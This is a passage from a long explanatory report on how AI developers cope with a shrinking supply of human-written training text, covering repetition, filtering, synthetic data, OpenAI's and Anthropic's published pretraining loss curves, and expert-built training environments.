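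Scanned books can add quality but not much volume. A million books of 100,000 words each would come to about 125 billion tokens, or 0.4% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. Educating Silicon puts academic articles at about 1 trillion tokens, which is also small. These sources matter if a page of a good textbook teaches a model more than a page of the average website, but they can't keep training sets doubling every year or two.

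Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That would roughly double the distinct usable text on the web, but they consider it uneconomical for general pretraining.

### Repeating the same text

The cheapest substitute for new text is to reuse old text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models that had made several passes over their data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) summarises the result as diminishing returns after about four passes. Based on the same experiments, the greatest possible gain from repetition is between 3 and 15 times. Villalobos and colleagues used a range of 3 to 5 in Epoch's estimate of the stock of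 text, because reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes.

That law assumes extra passes can never make a model worse, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that they can. Their models eventually began to overfit, meaning they memorised the training text and became worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff's team had seen this too, but left most of the overfitted runs out when fitting the law.

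Recent model designs make overfitting more likely. A conventional, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, over thirty times as many as it uses for any one token.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on equal numbers of tokens and varied how many of those tokens were distinct. For example, a model with 80 million active parameters was trained on 1.6 billion tokens, either all different or 50 million repeated 32 times. Repetition harmed dense models slightly at eight passes and badly beyond 64. Mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models on fresh text, but their performance dropped noticeably at four passes,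 and by 32 the dense models had overtaken them. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, not the number active.

The likely cause is how the routers assign text to experts. The assignments settle early in training, so each expert keeps receiving the same small share of the text and can memorise it. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a model during training, makes memorising harder. With enough dropout, the mixture-of-experts models beat the dense ones even after more than 64 passes, but no technique made repeated text as good as fresh text.

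Epoch's allowance for repetition therefore looks optimistic for mixtures of experts, including DeepSeek-V4 and Trinity Large. The largest model in the experiment had only 8.5 billion parameters in total, so the results don't establish an exact limit for frontier models. Developers also rarely repeat all their data equally. GPT-3 made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and less than one over its web pages. Jha and colleagues found that repeating academic papers did less harm when the papers made up a smaller share of a mixture with fresh web text, but this was not true of code. They suspect the reason is that academic writing resembles web text more closely than code does.

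### Using more computing power on a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They chose this question because, by the estimates they cite, web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, about as much language as Educating Silicon estimates a person encounters by age 20.

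With ordinary training methods, neither repetition nor size helped for long. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team had tuned the number of passes for each. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value for the larger models was over 30 times the usual one. With that change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

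loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and 3.43 is the level that an infinitely large model would approach. The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method known as ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text, so the averaged prediction is better than any single model's.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Average probability of the right token |
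|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 2.4% |
| Stronger weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 3.2% |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | 4.2% |

The team estimates that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. That figure depends on two successive extrapolations, because nobody can train infinitely many models. But an actual ensemble of five models matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text, and a single large model with strong weight decay matched it on 2.09 times as much. The baseline had already repeated its text as often as was useful, so these gains come on top of the gain from repetition.

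An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run because every member has to process each request. To reduce this, the team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one small model on both that text and the original text. The small model kept 83% of the improvement. In a separate test on mathematical web pages, an ensemble of eight that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while a model trained on all 73 billion scored 39.2%. A single model with the improved settings and 4 billion tokens scored 35.8%.

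This is the best evidence that developers can get much more out of the text they have, but doing so takes a very large amount of computation. The single model with 1.4 billion parameters made eight passes over its 200 million tokens, which takes about a thousand times as much computation as a Chinchilla-style run on the same text. At fourfold growth a year, computation for frontier training runs would take five years to increase that much. The team also trained its from-scratch models on at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the advantage persists with more text, but DeepSeek's training set is 20,000 times larger than the largest one they used for those models.

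### Keeping the text that developers throw away

Epoch's estimate excludes 60% to 90% of web text as too poor to train on. Mohri and colleagues tested whether models trained with enough computing power still need such filters. They took random samples of Common Crawl and applied five filters to the smallest sample, of about 670 million tokens. The mildest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, from the public dataset DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each dataset until further training stopped helping.

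The unfiltered text gave the worst results when models were trained with little computation, but with enough computation it gave the best for models with at least 330 million parameters. Smaller models didn't have enough capacity to absorb the low-quality text without losing something useful.

The team then deliberately added bad text to the training data. In one test, they added extra web pages with the words of each page shuffled into random order. A model with 330 million parameters did better with most of these additions than without them, even when shuffled text made up most of the training set. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, which may be enough to teach the model a connection. Mohri and colleagues still expect a model to learn the wrong capital if enough documents state it confidently, but they found few such documents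 in a small search of Common Crawl.

Larger collections need far more computation before filtering stops helping, though the team tested this with only one of the five filters. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after one pass for the smallest sample, but only after ten passes for a sample of 10 billion tokens. If the trend held for their full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10^30 operations. By their estimate, that is about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest current pretraining runs, and it is ten times the 2030 figure in a forecast they cite. The experiments used only dense models and no synthetic text.

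Before then, developers can gradually loosen their filters. Jha and colleagues found that filtered text was better than unfiltered text at the same number of passes, but that their models did better with one pass over raw web text than with 32 passes over strictly filtered text. The researchers expect the best choice to be between the two. The drawback of strict filtering therefore grows as text becomes scarce, and developers could later use some of the text they now discard.

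### Choosing better text

Better data has been one of the main sources of progress in open models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one publicly documented model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models by pairing old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They used benchmarks because comparing losses would be unfair when the models had trained on different text.

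At a budget of 10^19 operations, six years of better data were equivalent to 12.0 times as much computing power, and six years of better models to 3.7 times as much. The two improvements were mostly independent, which suggests that together they were equivalent to around 44 times as much.

The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens, while later ones covered far more of the web. But size probably explains little of the gain. By the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10^19 operations needs about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText had enough text for the run without repeating any. Most of the improvement must have come from better text. Pages for some recent collections are chosen by a program trained to predict which ones will improve a model's performance.

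Villalobos and colleagues were much less enthusiastic about selection, noting that it tends to help less than a threefold increase in data. The two results are closer than they look, because under the Chinchilla law 12 times the computation goes with about 3.5 times the text, and the 12-fold figure also includes six years of improvements in scraping and in extracting text from web pages.

Patel and Han warn that the result may not carry over to large models. Their runs used about a fifty-millionth of the computation of a frontier pretraining run. A small model has little capacity, so every poor page takes up room that a better one could have used. A large model may do better when trained on everything that might be useful, as Mohri and colleagues found. Patel and Han also argue that their measure undervalues work on model design, because much of that work kept very large training runs from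 failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in runs of 10^19 operations.

Selection can do only so much about a text shortage, because it can only choose from text that already exists. If data drove most past progress, as this experiment suggests for small models, a shortage of good text would matter more than the people who built the models might expect. Patel and Han accept this, and say that progress in pretraining could stall if synthetic text adds little. They didn't test synthetic text, and they say they have no particular reason to expect that outcome.

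### Text written by models

Models can produce almost unlimited text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The main objection to training on this text is the risk of model collapse, a term from 2023 work by Ilia Shumailov and others. When each new model trains on the output of the last, rare material disappears and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

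Suppose that an unusual expression appears in one document out of 10,000, and that a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If the next model trains on 10,000 documents that the first one generated, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. A model that has never seen the expression is unlikely to produce it, so later models probably won't recover it. The same thing happens to thousands of other rare words, facts and styles.

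Matthias Gerstgrasser and others replied in 2024 that developers don't have to discard the human text. If developers add each generation's synthetic text to the original collection, the rare material stays in the training set. Kim and colleagues call this the most optimistic work on the question, but object that its comparisons didn't hold computation and data equal.

Their own test did hold the human text fixed. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on the 200 million tokens, then had it generate new text without a prompt. They trained a second model of the same size from scratch on the original and generated text together. It did much better than the first, matching the loss the team had predicted for an infinitely large model without synthetic text.

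A student model can learn more than its teacher from the teacher's output because the student also has the original text, and no single model extracts everything from it. Kim and colleagues think that the student in effect combines the different things two models learned from the same text, much as an ensemble does. Synthetic text of this kind helps a developer use existing information more fully, but it doesn't supply facts that were missing from that information. The experiment also covered only one round of copying, whereas model collapse builds up over many.

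Developers often have a model rewrite existing documents. It might turn a rambling forum thread into a short explanation or a set of questions and answers. The facts still come from people, but the new wording makes it harder for the next model to memorise the sentences. For Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues prepared a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, including over 8 trillion synthetic ones. About 6.5 trillion of those were rewritten web text, close to a third of the mixture. *Motif 3* also lists synthetic questions and answers among its main ingredients.

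These figures show that developers are willing to base expensive training runs on rewritten text and can build a working model with it. No developer has enough new human writing to test how Trinity Large would have performed if trained on that instead. Like repetition and selection, rewriting is also limited by the supply of original text.

Synthetic text can go beyond the originals when something other than the model checks it. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that no person has written down, and a test suite can check a program in much the same way. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems using only synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues consider the evidence for this good in mathematics, programming and games, but much less clear in ordinary language, where no such checker exists.

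It is also becoming harder to assume that new web text was written by people. Mohri and colleagues used pages collected before 2023, which they think contain little machine-written material, and they expect its share to grow in later collections. *Motif 3*, by contrast, includes data gathered up to March 2026. For developers who want only human text, the usable stock may therefore have almost stopped growing, even as the web gets bigger.

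### Which step is weakest

The claim that nothing can replace new human text is the weakest part of the argument. Strictly speaking, Kim and colleagues' experiments refute it, because better training methods had the same effect as two to five times as much text, without any new writing.

The claim is harder to dismiss when put more carefully: repetition, stronger weight decay, looser filters and rewriting all multiply a limited stock of text, while demand grows by a similar factor every few years. If the fivefold gain held at the frontier, it would cover less than two years of growth at Epoch's rate of 2.4-fold a year, or about four years at the recent rate of 1.5-fold. Text that a checker has verified doesn't have this limit, but so far it covers only some subjects.

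Even if the text does run out, improvement would not have to stop immediately. A developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could still build larger models. Using the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would bring the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before improvement levelled off. The steady fall in the computation needed for a given performance may help too, although they don't know how much of it comes from better use of data. Their paper ends by predicting that developers will probably get past the shortage, although people often cite it as proof that progress will soon stop.

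Most of these ways around a shortage use computing power in place of text. Larger models cost more to train and run, unfiltered text helps only in enormous training runs, and the best results with a fixed amount of data came from training several models instead of one. A developer who runs short of text is therefore likely to notice first that each further improvement costs more.

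## What the labs' own measurements show

In November 2024, reporters wrote that new models at three leading laboratories had cost more than ever and improved less than the companies had hoped. Outsiders couldn't check the reports, because the laboratories kept their pretraining measurements secret. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs. The base models behind most of OpenAI's products had indeed barely improved between early 2023 and late 2025, but they improved steeply in 2026.

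### The reports of late 2024

The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI was training as the successor to GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to Bloomberg, Google's next version of Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and Anthropic had fallen behind schedule on Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, which collects these reports, adds public evidence. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, for later that year, then removed the promise from its website. Google had not announced a model of its largest size for more than a year. Both companies kept releasing smaller models that matched or beat their previous large ones.

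SemiAnalysis wrote instead that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as scaling predicted, but that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If Sonnet could learn most of what Opus could do, few customers would pay five times as much. Both accounts could be true, since a training run can lower the loss as predicted and still produce a model that disappoints a company hoping to sell it. Anthropic never released the model, so outsiders can't tell how good it was.

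Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarises the causes that Reuters gave: the companies had nearly run out of human-written text, were spending more for disappointing results, and had training set back by energy shortages. Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, told Tech Brew that she saw "a sort of saturated performance at the pre-training level" but plenty of room for improvement in post-training. Her institute had released post-training tools the week before, so she had a reason to recommend post-training, but OpenAI also favoured it during the following year.

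### Why GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the public received it poorly. GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which broke the earlier pattern of hundredfold increases. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

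Epoch AI's main explanation is that OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply after pretraining. Until September 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for reasoning then made post-training so much more productive that tripling its small budget helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pretraining with the same post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

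OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and each attempt costs more with a larger model. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and training tasks than it had time for. It was under time pressure because Anthropic's models were better than its own at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

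A shortage of chips also made a larger pretraining run impractical. Transformer reports Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. A run a hundred times larger would have needed about 800,000 of the newer H100s for the same time, since each H100 does the work of roughly three A100s. Even You's lower figure of at least 200,000 chips, for a run of 10^27 operations, was a large share of OpenAI's total. Most companies also had no single data centre big enough, and splitting a run between sites wastes computing power.

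Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote at the time that pretraining wasn't dead and would be worth scaling again once reasoning reached the same diminishing returns. Epoch AI expected reasoning to reach that point soon. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget, it would cost as much as pretraining after eight months, and increasing it further would no longer be cheap.

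A lack of text explains less of what happened in 2025. Epoch AI says it might hold back later models, as might a lack of RL environments, but doesn't use it to explain the size of GPT-5's pretraining run. xAI also tried using more resources. According to Transformer, it pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result without the better algorithms its rivals were working on. Grok 4 is only one model, and because evaluators judged the finished product, the comparison can't separate weak pretraining from weak post-training. It does suggest that chips and text weren't the only limits.

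### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models to support his proposal for common limits on development. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data. His essay states a few rounded values and shows the rest on a chart. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more exact figures, and IT之家 reports the same figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The last column below converts each loss into the average probability the model gave to the right token.

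| Base model of | Date | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The steady fall begins with GPT-5.3, and he puts GPT-5.5 at about the level of GPT-4.5. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test, a score Suleyman describes as close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

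The series supports part of what The Information reported in 2024. The loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, about a third of the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so Orion was a real but modest improvement in pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, which fits SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI built all three on the same base model.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

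The ratio also depends on which models appear on the chart. METR's version places each model at its release date, so a base model that OpenAI reused for several products appears several times with the same loss. The flat stretch therefore doesn't represent a series of failed attempts at better pretraining. An alternative is to track only OpenAI's lowest loss so far, which fell by about 0.114 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, over at least 27 months, and by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, over 21 months. By this measure, loss fell only about 30% faster in the second period.

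Both readings are correct. After GPT-4.5, OpenAI went about a year without releasing a better base model, then made more than two years' progress (at the earlier rate) in about nine months. METR's figure measures how fast the models available to customers improved during those months. The lowest loss so far is a better guide to the long-run pace, because it doesn't rise when OpenAI chooses to build products on a smaller, cheaper base model.

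### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses on 4 December. 机器之心 gives these values from his chart:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| First internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
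| Second internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 |
| Third internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Claude predicts better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

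Anthropic's curve bends more gently than OpenAI's, although 机器之心 describes it as plunging in 2026. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the third internal model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, twice as fast. That comparison overstates the recent pace, because it starts from an announced model's date and ends with a model that Anthropic hadn't released. The newest released model, Fable 5.2, is only 0.013 below Mythos Preview.

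Anthropic's curve also has a flat stretch, with three Sonnet models in a row at 0.279, but it ended sooner than OpenAI's. 机器之心 notes that the last step, from Fable 5.2 to the third internal model, was almost as large as the total decline between mid-2024 and mid-2025. That step was 0.012, so Anthropic must have had a model at about 0.267 by mid-2025, when OpenAI was still building products on a base model from the year before.

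Between February 2025 and November 2026, the lowest reported loss fell by similar percentages at the two companies, 16% at OpenAI and 19% at Anthropic. Comparing percentages avoids the problem of different units, because dividing by bytes instead of tokens, or using a different logarithm, scales all of a company's figures by the same factor. It doesn't correct for the difference in test data. Still, both companies measured a substantial fall with separate models, tests and staff, so a fault in OpenAI's test is unlikely to have produced the whole fall OpenAI measured.

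### What a test on OpenAI's code can measure

Pachocki chose the company's codebase because it provides the figure OpenAI relies on most to judge its pretraining. He warns that the test would be unfair to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability. The test could also overstate the general ability of the newest models. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mixture as a routine choice in pretraining. A developer that raised this share would probably get a lower loss on OpenAI's test even if its model predicted novels or news articles no better than before. The series therefore shows only that OpenAI's models have become better at predicting code. Pachocki argues that this reflects general intelligence, but a second series on ordinary prose would be better evidence.

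OpenAI also changed the tokenizer, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, to o200k in GPT-4o, with about 200,000. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01.

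If OpenAI didn't correct for the change of tokenizer, part of the apparent plateau is a measurement error. But the correction would affect only the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, not the flat stretch after it. It also couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. MAI-2 shares a tokenizer with OpenAI's models, but that doesn't rule out such a change.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and points out that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. A small test can still be useful for comparing models, because they all predict the same text and an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all. Repeated use is a bigger risk. If researchers keep the designs that score best on one small sample, some will suit that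 sample by chance, and the score will gradually overstate how well the models predict other text.

MAI-2 provides a partial check. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use the test, so it presumably hadn't spent years choosing designs by this score. Its model still reached 0.819, well below GPT-4.5's 0.876, so a model can evidently score that low without such tuning. But a single result can't show the shape of OpenAI's curve, which is what Ord questions. OpenAI could answer him by running all 13 models on a new sample of text and reporting the results in bits per byte.

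### Computing power, research and text

Raschka wanted the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. A rough calculation shows how much difference that could make. Under the Chinchilla law, if a developer divides its budget well between parameters and tokens, the removable loss (the part above the floor) shrinks in proportion to C^−k, where C is computation and k = ab/(a + b). With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, k is 0.18, and ten times the computation removes about a third of the removable loss. The table gives the extra computation needed to lower a model's loss from GPT-4.5's to GPT-6.2 Astra's with no improvement in method.

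| Assumed floor | Removable loss at 0.876 | Removable loss at 0.761 | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.676 | 0.561 | about 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.376 | 0.261 | about 8 times |
| 0.6 | 0.276 | 0.161 | about 20 times |

Epoch AI found that the computation used for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would be 17-fold over the 21 months between the two models. If either of the two lower floors is right, OpenAI could have achieved the whole improvement just by increasing computation at that rate. The exponents come from small models trained on other text, so the calculation is only a guide to what is possible. Outsiders don't know how large OpenAI's recent runs were, so they can't tell whether its methods improved a lot or hardly at all.

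Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments", but doesn't say how much each contributed. He writes that automation played a smaller part, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. He doesn't mention how much text OpenAI used, or whether it was new, repeated or synthetic.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw, offers a more detailed explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming together at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. In this account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied the research it had built up, and then used the chips it had accumulated in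 the meantime for several larger runs. gw guesses that OpenAI was already using GPT-6.2 Astra's base model five or six months after Spud, before Astra's release in November, which would have left time for a major training run of three to four months.

gw presents this as the explanation that others should have to beat, and doesn't claim that it is certainly true. It fits both readings of the loss series, since a backlog would produce a long pause and then rapid progress, with a much smaller change in the average pace. It also differs from Epoch AI's account in one important way. Epoch AI describes OpenAI as choosing post-training because it was the better investment, whereas gw describes a company that wanted to scale pretraining and couldn't. Both could be true if the cheaper option became more attractive after the first one failed.

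Anthropic's figures suggest that better methods can improve models a great deal. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less, including models that advanced the frontier. GPT-5 would have needed ten times that much to continue the old pattern. Kaplan says that algorithms have improved so fast that total training computation is now a much poorer guide to ability than loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run.

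A limit on computation also limits how much text a model can be trained on. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations would train a conventional model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. With the same computation, a smaller model with ten times as many tokens per parameter would be trained on about 58 trillion, including repeats. That is just under the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text on the public web. Anthropic could therefore have reached these losses without using all of that text, though its disclosure doesn't include how much it used.

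McCandlish's figure covers only single training runs. Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Epoch AI also points out that when a large model writes training data for a small one, it isn't clear whether the small model's total should include the computation that went into the large one. In 2024, SemiAnalysis described Anthropic using Claude 3.5 Opus this way. Some gains that seem to come from better algorithms may therefore come from computation the company used on another model.

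### The abilities that came with each level

Pachocki connects the falling loss with a series of new abilities. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, though he doesn't place either model on this scale. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. He says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8.

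OpenAI matched these abilities to losses after the fact. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in response to the chart that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. A list made this way will look orderly because loss usually falls from one generation to the next and each generation can do something new.

Mathematics is the best-documented case. OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year, so models earlier than the one at about 0.76 had a chance to solve them. But Mowshowitz's objection that everything was improving at once still applies, because OpenAI changed the post-training as well as the base model. A fairer test would apply the same post-training to several base models with different losses, then give them the same unsolved problems.

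Anthropic's figures show that, over a few months, lower loss went with higher ability, but the size of the drop in loss was a poor guide to how much ability improved. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 机器之心 reports 169.9 for Fable 5 and 174.6 for Fable 5.1, a gain of 4.7 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Fable 5.2 scored only 2 points more than Opus 5.5, although the loss fell three times as far. Across the three internal models, the scores rose from 175.8 to 181.8 and then to 186.3 as the loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225. Post-training and software also changed between these models.

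Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. That makes his prediction hard to test, because almost any impressive new result in that range would seem to confirm it. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, a company starting from 0.732 in November 2026 would enter the range in early February 2027 and reach the bottom of it by late March. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, so a flat stretch in the next chart could reflect a deliberate pause rather than difficulty with pretraining.

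## Building for size and building for a purpose

OpenAI's products improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025, although the base models behind most of them hardly changed. Much of that progress came from developers picking something their models did badly, paying experts to write tasks and marking schemes for it, and training the models on those tasks until they did better. DePue credits this work with much of the recent visible progress, while Pachocki thinks it mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has already produced.

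### What the developer decides first

A developer building for size starts with a computing budget and uses a scaling law to divide it between parameters and tokens. The developer trains the model and then finds out what it can do. Pachocki writes about pretraining similarly. He expects new abilities at a loss of about 0.7 but can't say which ones.

A developer building for a purpose starts with an ability, such as reviewing a merger agreement. The team works out which documents, software and judgements the job involves, has people build training material to match, and decides how much training the model needs. Brendan Foody, who runs the data supplier Mercor, says his customers often want to be among the best on a particular leaderboard. His company considers what that is worth to them, then works out the number of tasks and the price.

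Either approach can produce models of any size. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic trained the very large Claude 3.5 Opus and then used it to generate training data for the smaller Sonnet. According to 机器之心, Anthropic post-trained four models of increasing size, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, in the same round in 2026. Fable 5.2, the largest, is a product of both approaches.

Building for a purpose doesn't have to produce a specialized model. Some projects are very narrow. The mattress company Eight Sleep wanted its beds to detect snoring, and its supplier enlisted more than 50,000 people to label snores. But Foody says frontier laboratories want to cover every kind of task people do on a computer. A model trained for thousands of purposes would seem like a general assistant to its users.

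The distinction between building for size and building for a purpose also doesn't match the one between pretraining and post-training. DePue includes "midtraining" in purpose-focused work. This stage usually comes near the end of pretraining, and the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller selection of high-quality material. A developer can also build for size in post-training by spending more computing power on the tasks it already has.

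Better algorithms help with both approaches. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credits them with many recent gains. A model can therefore improve without being larger or having more purpose-built data.

### From a lawyer's case to a scored task

The most detailed public accounts of this work come from companies that sell it. Foody explained Mercor's process in a talk that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, also quotes executives from Mercor's competitors Surge AI, Scale AI and Snorkel AI. The suppliers' descriptions of the process are probably more reliable than their claims about how much it is needed.

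A lab first chooses a field. The suppliers say demand is highest where work is valuable and easy to check, which puts software engineering first, followed by finance and consulting. Law is also in demand, although its results are harder to check. The supplier then divides the field into parts. For consulting, Foody would list the industries a firm works in, the types of consulting it does in each industry, and the reports a consultant might write for each type.

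It then hires people who do the job. Until about 2024, crowd workers did most of this work, writing example answers or picking the better of two chatbot replies. Labs now want lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, as much as about 5,000 people working full time. In one of Foody's examples, an expert earns $150 an hour, while Surge AI's platform became known for paying around $30.

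The experts help build an environment, which Foody describes as having three parts. The "world" contains the files and messages a worker would have on a real project. The "apps" are working copies of programs such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365. The "tasks" are instructions, each with a method of scoring the result.

For one legal environment that Mercor has published, lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project. They outlined all the emails, messages and documents, down to the size of the files. AI models helped write the contents, and Mercor loaded the files into a copy of Google Workspace. In one task, the model has to compare the maximum total liability of an oil tanker company with that of an energy company under a petroleum law. To do this, it has to find the relevant documents among all the others, as a junior lawyer would.

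### Turning an expert's judgement into a score

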